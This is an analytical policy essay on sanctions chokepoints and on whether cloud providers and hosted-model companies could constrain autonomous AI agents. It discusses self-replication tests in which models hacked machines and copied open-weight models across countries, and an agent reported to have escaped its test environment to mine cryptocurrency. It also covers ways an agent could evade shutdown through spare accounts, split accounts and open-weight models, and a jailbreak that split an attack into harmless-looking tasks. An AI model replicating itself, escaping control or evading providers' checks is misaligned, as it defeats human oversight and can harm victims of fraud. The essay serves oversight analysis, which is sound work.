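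A7's other business looks more like the Iranian networks. It uses hundreds of "sub-agents", companies that keep sanctioned customers out of the visible payment chain, according to MLex's *A7 Network uses ‘constellation’ of sub-agents to access financial system, US says*. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) explains that these companies use false documents to pass the payments off as ordinary trade.

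A7 claims to have handled payments worth $91.5 billion, equal to about 13% of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. FinCEN found $17 billion passing through the sub-agents between January 2025 and June 2026, according to *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the total A7 claims. A7 may be exaggerating, FinCEN may have found only part of the business, or both.

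On 1 October 2026 FinCEN proposed banning transfers that involve the sub-agents. The Treasury also accused A7 of serving Iran's central bank and the IRGC, an accusation A7 "categorically rejects", according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Blacklists Russia's A7 Payment Platform Over Alleged Sanctions Evasion* (2026). Fradkov had told an interviewer in August, "Our own infrastructure isn't just one bank, one route, or one country."

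In response, the EU has begun to target whole countries. Its July 2026 sanctions package banned dealings with 14 crypto platforms and created a power to ban crypto services from any country that helps Russia evade sanctions, according to TRM Labs' *EU's 21st Package Extends Crypto Sanctions to Third Countries*. Using that power would spare the EU from having to sanction each new exchange separately, but it would also cut off honest firms in the same country.

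### Does use wear a chokepoint out?

Each sanctioned country has a reason to build another payment route, and other countries may join it in case they are sanctioned next. *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting* argues that heavy use of sanctions is slowly weakening them in this way. The United States made 743 sanctions designations in 2021 and more than 2,200 in 2022. The essay acknowledges that no rival is close to replacing the dollar, but warns that fewer payments will pass through places where Washington can see or stop them.

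Ruggi puts more weight on the network effects that Farrell and Newman described, and notes that CIPS and SPFS have struggled to overcome SWIFT's head start.

The dollar's position in 2025 looks strong on most measures.

| Measure | Dollar | Yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Official foreign currency reserves | about 57% | about 2% |
| Currency trades (each trade counts for two currencies, so shares add up to 200%) | 89% | about 9% |
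| Payments through SWIFT | just under half | about 3% |
| Trade finance through SWIFT | about 80% | about 7% |

The dollar's share of foreign exchange reserves, the usual evidence that its dominance is eroding, fell from 71% in 1999 to 59% at the end of 2021 and about 57% in 2025. It fell by roughly half a percentage point a year both before and after the great increase in sanctions in 2022, so sanctions don't seem to have sped up the decline. Exchange rates also move the share, even when no central bank sells dollars. But these figures leave out gold, which central banks have bought at about twice their earlier pace since 2022. Gold in a country's own vault is safe from foreign sanctions, which is probably part of the reason some central banks bought it.

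The yuan's share of SWIFT payments fell from 4.7% in July 2024 to 2.9% in June 2025. These figures understate the yuan's use, because SWIFT's data omit some yuan payments. China now makes about half of its cross-border payments in yuan, up from almost none in 2010.

Russia and China have almost entirely stopped using the dollar in their trade with each other, even though the dollar's global share has barely changed. Clayton and colleagues calculate that a rival with even a tenth of the market can greatly reduce the power of whoever controls the chokepoint.

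The two views are partly about different powers. Washington is already losing its ability to watch and block payments between countries like Russia and China, as the essay warns. Its ability to frighten their banks has lasted better, because those banks want dollars for the rest of their business. In 2024, for example, Chinese banks turned away Russian payments that were already in yuan. Ruggi's argument about network effects suggests that banks will want dollars for a long time.

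An enforcer can also weaken a threat by making exceptions to it. In April 2026 the Treasury let buyers take delivery of Russian crude that was already on ships, to avoid a sudden rise in oil prices. According to the Georgetown essay, this taught buyers and banks that Washington relaxes enforcement when markets are tight. That seems right, though carrying out the threat might have lost the United States more support than the exception did.

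### What a leaky chokepoint still achieves

Getting around a chokepoint costs money, but there is little systematic evidence of how much it adds to each payment. Press reports in 2024 described payment agents charging Russian companies commissions of up to about 6%, though those rates may reflect the worst months or the riskiest customers.

Prices of goods give a broader measure. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of export-controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by about 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with about 9% for the same goods sold elsewhere. The gap includes the costs of evading export controls, extra transport costs and markups by sellers whose buyers have few alternatives, so banks account for only part of it. Higher prices also mean the dollar value of Russia's imports can hold steady while the quantity of goods falls.

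A higher cost deters some trade more than others. Suppose a payment agent charges 5%. An importer who makes 4% on shoes will stop importing them, while an army that needs machine tools will pay. A chokepoint that can be bypassed for a fee may therefore stop harmless trade more effectively than the trade the enforcer cares about most. Banks can offset this by checking payments for sensitive goods more strictly, which may help explain why China's exports of high-priority goods to Russia fell after December 2023.

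Delay can matter as much as cost. A factory that waits six weeks for a payment to clear has to hold more stock or stop production, and its supplier may prefer another customer. Each time the enforcer closes an exchange or adds a front company to a sanctions list, the target has to rebuild part of its payment route, and money in transit can get stuck.

Financial chokepoints are harder to get around for targets that operate on a large scale. A country that sells a million barrels of oil a day needs payment routes that can carry billions of dollars a month, and large flows are easier to notice. Someone who needs only one shipment of parts, or a few thousand dollars' worth of a service, can use a route that would be far too small and expensive for a country.

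## What an AI agent that moves needs in order to keep running

One copy of a capable AI agent can run on rented computers for roughly $1,000 to $4,000 a month, which makes it one of the small customers that financial chokepoints are least effective against. But an agent needs more than a way to pay, and each of its other needs gives an enforcer another firm to approach.

A relocating AI agent is an AI system that acts over long periods and whose running copy can move to another host, provider or country. Moving it mostly means copying files: the agent's instructions, its records of past work, its passwords, the keys to its money and sometimes the AI model itself.

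### Who moves the agent

Often the operator will move the agent. Suppose a company in Singapore runs an agent that sends fraudulent investment offers, and moves it from a German host to a Brazilian one after complaints. The company still has directors, an office and a bank account in Singapore. An enforcer can pursue the company like any other mobile actor, and the agent only makes moving easier.

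An agent might also pay its own costs and move itself. No person then decides on the move, and perhaps nobody knows where the agent is running. An enforcer has no one to fine or arrest, so it can act only through the firms that supply the agent.

Some agents would fall between these cases. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to divide the money between an agent's creator and the agent's copies. If they all share one cryptocurrency wallet, the creator can stop the copies by emptying it, and a court can order the creator to do so. If each copy has its own wallet but sends part of its surplus to the creator, the money can still be traced to a person, although that person may be unable to stop the agent. If the copies keep everything, there is no shared wallet to empty and no payment to the creator to trace. Qu and colleagues expect the first two arrangements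 to appear earlier because creators want the profits. If so, enforcers will usually have a person to look for at first.

An agent can also lose its operator without moving. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that keep trading after their owners die or lose their keys. They write that such an agent "can only go bankrupt", and that anyone can revive it by sending it money.

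### What the agent has to obtain

| What it needs | Who supplies it | Can the agent stock it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | The company that runs the model | No, it pays as it uses the model |
| An open-weight model | Anyone who has a copy of the files | Yes, with one download |
| Computing power | Cloud companies, people renting out their own machines, hardware sellers | Not if it rents; yes if someone buys machines for it |
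| Storage and network access | Cloud companies, internet providers | It can keep spare copies of its files, but needs a working connection |
| Money | Customers, donors, its operator | Yes |
| Accounts with other services | Cloud companies, email providers, freelance websites, exchanges | It can open spare accounts, but the supplier can close them |

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so an agent that uses one still depends on that provider after moving from Germany to Brazil. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive. Once the agent has a copy, the developer can't take it back.

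The agent still needs hardware to run the model on. Most agents would rent specialised chips called GPUs by the hour, either from a cloud company or from a network through which individuals let out their own machines. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how crypto and AI fit together, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) think small jobs such as running a finished model are likely to be cheaper on these networks. They caution that nobody has compared the costs systematically.

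An AI agent that runs on its own hardware doesn't have to rent from a cloud provider, but cheap hardware is very slow. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $825 in total and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one. At that speed, a 700-token email takes about half an hour. The agent also needs someone to plug the boxes in and pay for the electricity.

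### What a wallet changes

Money is the easiest of an agent's continuing needs to store. Whoever has the secret keys to a cryptocurrency wallet controls it, so an agent can hold money in one without asking a bank to accept a customer that isn't a person. Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that this makes the agents autonomous.

Allen and colleagues argue that the claim confuses two kinds of autonomy. An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following a fixed script. It has "execution autonomy" if other people can't tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet automates payments, so the agent can pay without waiting for a human to approve each one, but ordinary financial companies can offer that too. It provides neither kind of autonomy, and whoever runs the agent's servers can still switch them off.

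This answers the marketing well, but it does not rule out an agent that combines a wallet with other protections. Hu and Fangting describe agents that keep their keys in sealed hardware even their creators can't open, and that buy computing power through decentralised networks. They say nobody can shut such an agent down. This is true of the blockchain that records the agent's money, because thousands of computers maintain it together. But the model has to run on a physical machine, which its owner can unplug. The agent becomes hard to stop only if it can find another machine each time this happens.

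### From tool to independent agent

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that acquires the resources to keep itself running and acts without continuing human participation. They describe four levels of progress toward such an agent.

1. The agent can carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computers and money.
2. It controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. It still depends on a particular host or account, so closing that one account can stop it however much money it has.
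3. It can start new copies elsewhere, so that losing one copy doesn't end the whole group.
4. It can also change its own strategy, tools and code when a website changes its rules or a source of income dries up.

At the third level, survival depends on whether new copies start faster than hosts remove existing ones. Suppose there are ten copies, and each day the group adds 5% to its number while hosts remove 8%. The group shrinks by 3% a day and has about four copies left after 30 days. If hosts remove only 3%, it grows by 2% a day and reaches about 18 copies in the same period. This assumes that hosts find the copies one at a time. If they learn to recognise something all the copies share, they could remove most of them at once.

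Existing systems already have some features of the higher levels. Agents on Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024, hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money and create successor agents. Hu and Fangting cite a study that found some lines of agents survived and others died out. Qu and colleagues point out that most such projects depend on selling novelty tokens, so a policy change by one platform could end their income.

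They call fully independent agents "a near-term possibility", but identify several remaining obstacles. Small errors accumulate over long tasks. An agent that rewrites its own instructions may lose abilities. Researchers also lack good tests of profit, since most tests count completed tasks and ignore what the agent spent on them.

Qu and colleagues also argue that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common these agents are, but not whether they exist. That is probably right, since an enforcer would have to find every copy to eliminate them. But for most purposes the number matters a great deal. An enforcer that reduced 10,000 fraudulent agents to ten would have solved most of the problem.

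### What tests have found

*RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on 86 tasks that an agent would need to perform to copy itself and stay running, and found no credible threat of self-replication at the time. The models could rent cloud computers, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), several of these abilities were improving by the third quarter of that year, though only in controlled and simplified settings. The tests measure each step separately, and UK AISI does not claim that a model that passes them all could combine them.

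Later tests combined them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, measured how often a model could break into another computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there.

| Model | Release | Successful attempts, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
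| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models can't copy themselves because they have no access to their own parameters, so they installed an open-weight model instead. Open-weight models copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one GPU, did so in 16 of 48 attempts. In a separate run, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the start.

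The researchers made the target computers easy to break into and left them undefended, so success rates against well-run systems would be lower. They also told the models to do it, so the results measure ability and not inclination. A self-supporting agent has to last for months, and a run of under three hours can't test that.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (October 2026), who work at Anthropic, reported that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 could complete the whole process in simplified tests. In one test, it reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, but the devices lacked a normal protection, so Saxton notes that Zhou and Freeman treat this result as an upper bound. They expect small models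 to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A group of such copies might take days to double, but it would have no central point where anyone could shut it off.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) seem more sceptical in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from the same month. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. But they covered only systems available up to mid-2025, before most of the improvement that Air and colleagues measured. Their criticism of the methods is less dated. None of the 19 studies they reviewed, on replication and other dangerous abilities, scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world.

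Developers might release a model even if it can copy itself. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has removed self-replication from the thresholds for one of its safeguard levels, and that OpenAI now treats it as a research topic that doesn't delay releases.

### A monthly budget

Qu and colleagues say an agent supports itself when

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

E[R] is the agent's expected income over some period. Its costs are running the model, outside tools, rented servers and storage, payment fees, and work wasted on failures.

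The budget below covers one copy running continuously for a month (730 hours). For the hosted model, it uses a figure of about a dollar an hour, which Qu and colleagues cite for MiniMax M2.5. The other two columns use the hardware from Air and colleagues' tests, with one A100 GPU for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and two H100s for a 122-billion-parameter one. GPU prices vary widely, so the budget assumes round figures of $1.50 an hour for an A100 and $2.50 for an H100, within the range that smaller cloud companies charged in 2025. The remaining costs are illustrative: $50 for a server and storage, $100 for tools, 10% on top for failures and 2% for payment fees.

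| Monthly cost | Hosted model | 27B model, one A100 | 122B model, two H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $730 | $1,095 | $3,650 |
| Server, storage and network | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Outside tools | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Failures and retries | $88 | $125 | $380 |
| Payment fees | $19 | $27 | $84 |
| Total | $987 | $1,397 | $4,264 |

Most of the budget goes to computing power. If the price of an A100 doubled, the middle total would rise to about $2,600. If the agent worked and rented the GPU for only eight hours a day, the total would fall to about $580. The larger model is not always worth its price, since in Air and colleagues' main test the 27-billion-parameter model succeeded more often than the older 122-billion-parameter one.

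There is much less evidence on income. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would earn about $870 a month, $120 less than the lowest total in the table. But the figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's creator and covers only one week, and a blogging platform might well stop paying for posts produced that quickly.

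Freelance work pays better if the client accepts it. The agent with the 27-billion-parameter model would need seven $200 jobs a month to keep running. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, a leading agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. At that rate it would have to attempt 280 jobs to get paid for seven, and the other 273 clients would probably get it banned. Agents have improved a lot since then, so these figures will soon be out of date.

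An honest agent that starts with nothing would therefore fail first at earning a steady income. The gap is small enough that better models or cheaper GPUs could close it. Growth would take more money, since the agent would have to earn about $2,800 to start one new copy each month with a month's costs in reserve.

Crime could close the gap sooner. A fraud that takes $5,000 from one victim covers the middle budget for more than three months, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may discover this for itself. It could also avoid rent by using other people's computers without permission, but only until the owners noticed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent that, according to researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without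 permission.

An operator or a donor can remove the agent's need to earn income. About $16,800 would keep the 27-billion-parameter model running for a year. The agent would then depend most on its accounts, because money in a wallet can't keep it running if the cloud company has closed its account. It would need another account ready, probably with a company that asks for identification, and the models in *RepliBench* struggled to pass identity checks.

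## Cloud providers and hosted models as chokepoints

An agent that loses its cloud account can easily open another if cloud companies don't check who their customers are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require these checks. The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious ones.

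Egan and Heim worried less about agents than about a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022, the controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American AI chips, but the companies could still rent them over the internet. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to know who was training the most powerful models.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a cloud company would add up the hours of chip use each customer had bought, as it already does for billing, and convert them into a total number of calculations. They suggested an initial threshold of about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4. When a customer neared the threshold, the company would verify the customer's registration, directors and owners, and ask what the computing was for. It would report high-risk customers to the government, which could order it to refuse service to some of them.

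Egan and Heim preferred this to banning Chinese customers altogether, which might push China to build its own systems. They also pointed out that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can take back an exported chip.

The high threshold was meant to keep compliance costs low. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, but the cloud scheme would cover very few customers, since few would come near the scale of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Customers could also evade a known threshold. After the US required banks to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller transactions, and an AI developer could similarly divide a project between several cloud companies.

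Egan and Heim discuss agents only in a footnote, which imagines an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They want cloud companies to check that such customers are real legal entities. But a small agent would never come near a threshold based on GPT-4, so nobody would check it. Checking small customers too would bring in a vast number of ordinary people and businesses, and the scheme would no longer be cheap.

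Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expanded the proposal into four roles for cloud companies:

- As securers, they protect AI models and data from theft.
- As record keepers, they store information about who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether customers are using the computers as they said they would.
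- As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

These roles include reporting and refusal, so a government could ask cloud companies to do much of what it asks of banks. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI work may move to countries with weaker rules unless many governments adopt the scheme.

### What a provider can see

A cloud company knows the name, payment details and internet addresses a customer has given it, though the customer can fake many of these. It also knows which chips the customer rents and for how long, which is very hard to fake because the bill depends on it. It can measure power use and traffic between machines, but it normally can't read the customer's code or data, and so can't tell which model is running or what the model is doing.

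Heim and colleagues think these measurements are probably enough to recognise the training of a very large model, because such a job keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data in characteristic patterns. In one set of experiments, software using measurements of this kind told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, and real customers' jobs would be more varied. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that nobody has systematically tested these methods on customers who disguise their work.

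Even 95% accuracy would be of little use for finding rare agents. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 customers, ten of whom run fraudulent agents, and has software that correctly classifies 95% of the fraudulent customers and 95% of the honest ones. Nobody has built such software, but it would flag nine or ten of the fraudulent customers and about 5,000 honest ones.

Heim and colleagues consider closing a customer's account highly feasible, and cloud companies do it routinely. They cannot currently stop one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A cloud company is more likely to learn about a harmful agent from the agent's victims than from its use of chips.

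Microsoft relied on outside information when it restricted an Israeli military intelligence unit's use of its cloud in 2025. In August, *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls there. Microsoft reviewed its own business records without reading the stored data, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and disabled some of the unit's services in September. By then, according to the newspaper, the unit had moved the data out and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

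### The law in late 2026

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report foreigners who train very capable models. The identity check would have applied to rentals of any size, even a single chip. But the department did not finalize the proposal, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty in January 2025.

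American cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify customers in spring 2026, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. The article cites Shenzhen University, which used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has since addressed the problem by restricting chip exports. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced AI chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote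 Access* (2026) explains that data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 (90 days) to get a licence. Otherwise they risk future export restrictions.

*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the rule also requires overseas data centres serving these customers to identify their end users. A data centre in Malaysia becomes an intermediary because it needs American chips, much as a foreign bank becomes one because it needs dollars. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

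BIS measures "significant" by total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, and sets the threshold at 12 million. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 and an A100 about 5,000, so roughly 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s would reach the threshold. BIS adds together data centres that are linked and work as one, but an operator might stay below the threshold by keeping its data centres separate.

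The rule seems to leave out data centres in the United States, because renting out a chip there doesn't export it. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access directly, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). As of mid-November, the Senate had not passed it. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. A milder bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

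The EU and Britain appear to have no equivalent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act divides duties among companies that provide AI models, build systems with them or use those systems. A company that only rents out computers falls into none of these groups. Britain relies mostly on voluntary agreements with AI developers.

China and India have gone further. China's Cybersecurity Law has required many internet companies to verify customers' real identities since 2017, and Chinese cloud companies do so. In 2022 India ordered data centres, cloud companies and virtual private network (VPN) services to record customers' validated names and addresses and keep them for five years. Such rules can drive away providers as well as customers. Several large VPN companies responded to India's order by removing their servers from the country, and ExpressVPN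 continued to offer Indian internet addresses from machines in Singapore and Britain.

### Two cut-offs at Microsoft

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and the Treasury listed the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies could no longer provide him with most services. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. The date of the cut-off is not public, so it could have come anywhere from days to three months after the listing.

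Who disconnected Khan is also disputed. Microsoft said that it never stopped or suspended services to the court, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection. That statement leaves open whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did so to protect its other accounts. Either way, an official in The Hague lost his email because of American sanctions, without any court order there.

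Khan needed only a new email account, but the court had to consider whether it might lose its services too. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German state-owned company. Replacing software across an organisation takes much longer, and the court had time to do it only because it had not lost all its services at once.

Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, lost its Microsoft services on 22 July 2025, four days after the EU sanctioned it. Staff could not use their email or Teams, and Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data despite having paid for its licences. It moved its email to Rediff, an Indian company, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court ruled.

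No public order required Microsoft to suspend Nayara's services, and Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law did. EU sanctions bind Microsoft's European subsidiaries, and the company may have feared penalties there, but it did not publicly explain its legal reasoning. After restoring the services, Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about how to keep them running.

Microsoft cut Nayara off quickly but only briefly, and the refinery kept running. Microsoft was also subject to India's courts, so Nayara could challenge the cut-off there. An agent without an owner would have no one to sue on its behalf.

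### Hosts that serve criminals

Some hosting companies, known as bulletproof hosts, attract customers by promising to ignore complaints and police requests. Like some banks, they have little to lose. Governments sanctioned several of them in 2025.

On 11 February the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had rented servers to the LockBit ransomware gang. The next day Dutch police seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam, which took them offline immediately, as a sanctions listing alone would not have done. Little is publicly known about where the customers went.

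The EU sanctioned Stark Industries, a hosting company run by two Moldovan brothers, on 20 May. The security company Recorded Future found that Stark had begun to rearrange its network before the announcement, probably because news of the sanctions had leaked. The business carried on under a new name with a Dutch company, so its customers hardly needed to move.

The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a hosting company in St Petersburg, on 1 July. By 20 July, according to the security company Silent Push, Aeza was moving its internet addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore in November, about four months later. Hypercore resembles the Iranian front companies, but moving a host also requires internet addresses and connections to other networks, which outsiders can observe more easily than bank transfers.

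Criminals can also use large cloud companies' services through a reseller. In May 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Funnull, a company in the Philippines that bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to operators of investment scams. The Treasury linked the scams to more than $200 million in losses reported by American victims. The cloud companies could see Funnull but not necessarily its customers, just as an American bank can see a foreign bank's account but may not see who is paying through it. To close this gap, identity checks would have to cover the reseller's customers.

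### One agent among ordinary customers

An agent needs a computer the whole time it runs, so cloud computing easily meets the condition of need. The condition that substitutes be scarce is much harder to meet, because one agent needs only a single chip, which thousands of smaller hosts could supply. Replacing the largest providers for a whole country's companies would be harder. Synergy Research Group estimated that in mid-2025 Amazon had about 30% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, and the remaining suppliers would struggle to make up for the loss of all three.

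Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among other providers or move it to another country. An enforcer would therefore have to reach almost every host, including those in countries that don't cooperate.

Recognising the agent is also difficult because running a model takes much less computing power than training one. The following table compares an agent on one A100 with a training run of 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. It assumes the training run uses 10,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed, and uses the same chip prices as the earlier monthly budget.

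| What the provider can measure | Large training run | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 H100s | One A100 |
| Duration | About 29 days | As long as it can pay |
| Chip-hours in a month | About 7 million | 730 |
| Monthly bill for chips | About $17.6 million | About $1,100 |
| Total processing performance | About 158 million | About 5,000 |

Running its A100 at full speed, the agent would need about 1,000 years to reach 10²⁵ calculations. It also uses about 0.04% of the computing power that counts as significant under the November rule. That rule concerns companies with headquarters in particular countries, and an agent without an operator has no headquarters.

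Most existing rules cover only training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could oversee models in use, finds that the thresholds in the EU, American and British approaches do not address the computing power used to run a model. Egan and Heim's proposal also leaves this out.

A large group of agents is easier to notice. About 2,400 copies on A100s at one provider would reach the November threshold, and even a few hundred would make the operator a large enough customer for sales staff to notice. But the operator could spread the copies among many accounts, and the provider would then need to link them by shared payment details, internet addresses or behaviour. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, though they warn that American competition law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

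Large cloud companies have a strong incentive to comply. In the middle budget, the agent pays its hosts about $1,145 a month. If 20% of that is profit, a host makes less than $3,000 a year. A single careful investigation could cost that much, so the host, like a bank with a doubtful small customer, does better to close the account, even if this policy hurts honest customers who run unusual software. A bulletproof host has the opposite incentive, because it would lose its reputation among criminals if it cooperated.

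Banking history suggests that incentives also depend on visible enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored a reporting law for more than a decade while regulators did not enforce it. After the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, though customers also became more evasive. An identity rule for cloud companies might achieve little until a regulator punishes someone for breaking it.

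A provider can close an account in seconds, but that may not stop an AI agent that can restart elsewhere. In the test by Air and colleagues, a model copied itself across four countries in less than three hours. An agent with a spare account and a recent backup could restart sooner than that. An agent that first had to pass an identity check might take much longer, or fail. Identity checks would also make spare accounts scarcer, so they could help even when they don't reveal what the agent is doing.

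An operator can open the accounts in its own name or pay other people to do so. The identity check then gives an investigator someone to question, which is useful if that person lives within the investigator's reach. An agent acting alone would need a stolen or borrowed identity. Models struggled with identity checks in *RepliBench*, but later models may not.

### Hosted models

The most capable models from companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are normally available only as hosted services. If the provider closes an agent's account, the agent loses the model it uses to decide what to do, even though its files, wallet and rented server are untouched.

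Hosted models are a stronger chokepoint than rented chips because very few companies offer the best models, and the leading companies are within reach of American law. The provider can also examine the text going in and out, so it can look for fraud or hacking directly instead of guessing from power use.

Anthropic used this ability in September 2025 against a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state. The group was using Claude to carry out most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations. Anthropic says it banned accounts as it identified them over ten days and warned the victims. By then the attackers had broken into a small number of the targets. They had got past the model's safeguards by posing as a security company and dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless separately. So reading the text helps a provider recognise an attack, but the provider may need days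 to see that a series of ordinary-looking requests is part of one.

Customers can also return under other names. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million answers from Claude, which it does not offer in China. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 answers each, which would look unremarkable for a software company. The companies allegedly used resellers to collect training data for their own models, and an agent's operator could buy access the same way.

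Ansari's *Beyond Training* explains why identity checks are harder for hosted models than for training. A company that trains a large model makes a big, long-term commitment and is easy to identify. A hosted model receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other software, and the provider may know only the company that built an app, not the person using it. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some business customers for government identification before giving them access to its most advanced models, which shows checks are possible for at least part of the market.

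The AI Act's division of duties makes this harder. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what each company knows. The model's provider sees the requests, the company that built the agent knows which tools it can use, and the customer knows what the agent is for, but each may have too little information to recognise a harmful plan.

Ansari rates 20 ways of overseeing deployed models and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't highly skilled. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

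### The open-weight objection

An agent can avoid the provider by using an open-weight model. Ansari discusses a paper by Alexander, who argues that highly capable open-weight models make control through computing chokepoints partly obsolete, because people can run them without the few large cloud companies. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further, can also remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

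This objection largely holds for agents that don't need the best models. The 27-billion-parameter open-weight model that copied itself in the tests by Air and colleagues costs only about $400 a month more to run than the hosted model in the earlier budget, and that difference is unlikely to deter a fraudulent operator.

The hosted model in that budget, MiniMax M2.5, is open-weight. If MiniMax closed the agent's account, the agent could buy access to the same model from another company or run its own copy. A hosted model is a real chokepoint only if its developer keeps the parameters private.

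Those models are usually better, but the advantage doesn't last. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models overall. It based this estimate on standard tests, which may overstate the abilities of open-weight models if their developers focus on test results. The gap could be wider on long, messy tasks.

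If a new hosted model can find software flaws that earlier models missed, a provider that keeps attackers from using it for even a few months gives defenders time to find and fix those flaws first. This protection ends when an open-weight model becomes good enough for the same task. Open-weight models are probably already good enough for a simple investment scam.

Cost weakens the objection more than the delay does. The best open-weight models are much larger than the one that fits on a single A100. For example, a model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 700 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. Renting two such servers would cost an agent about $29,200 a month at $2.50 per chip-hour, over 20 times the cost of running the small model.

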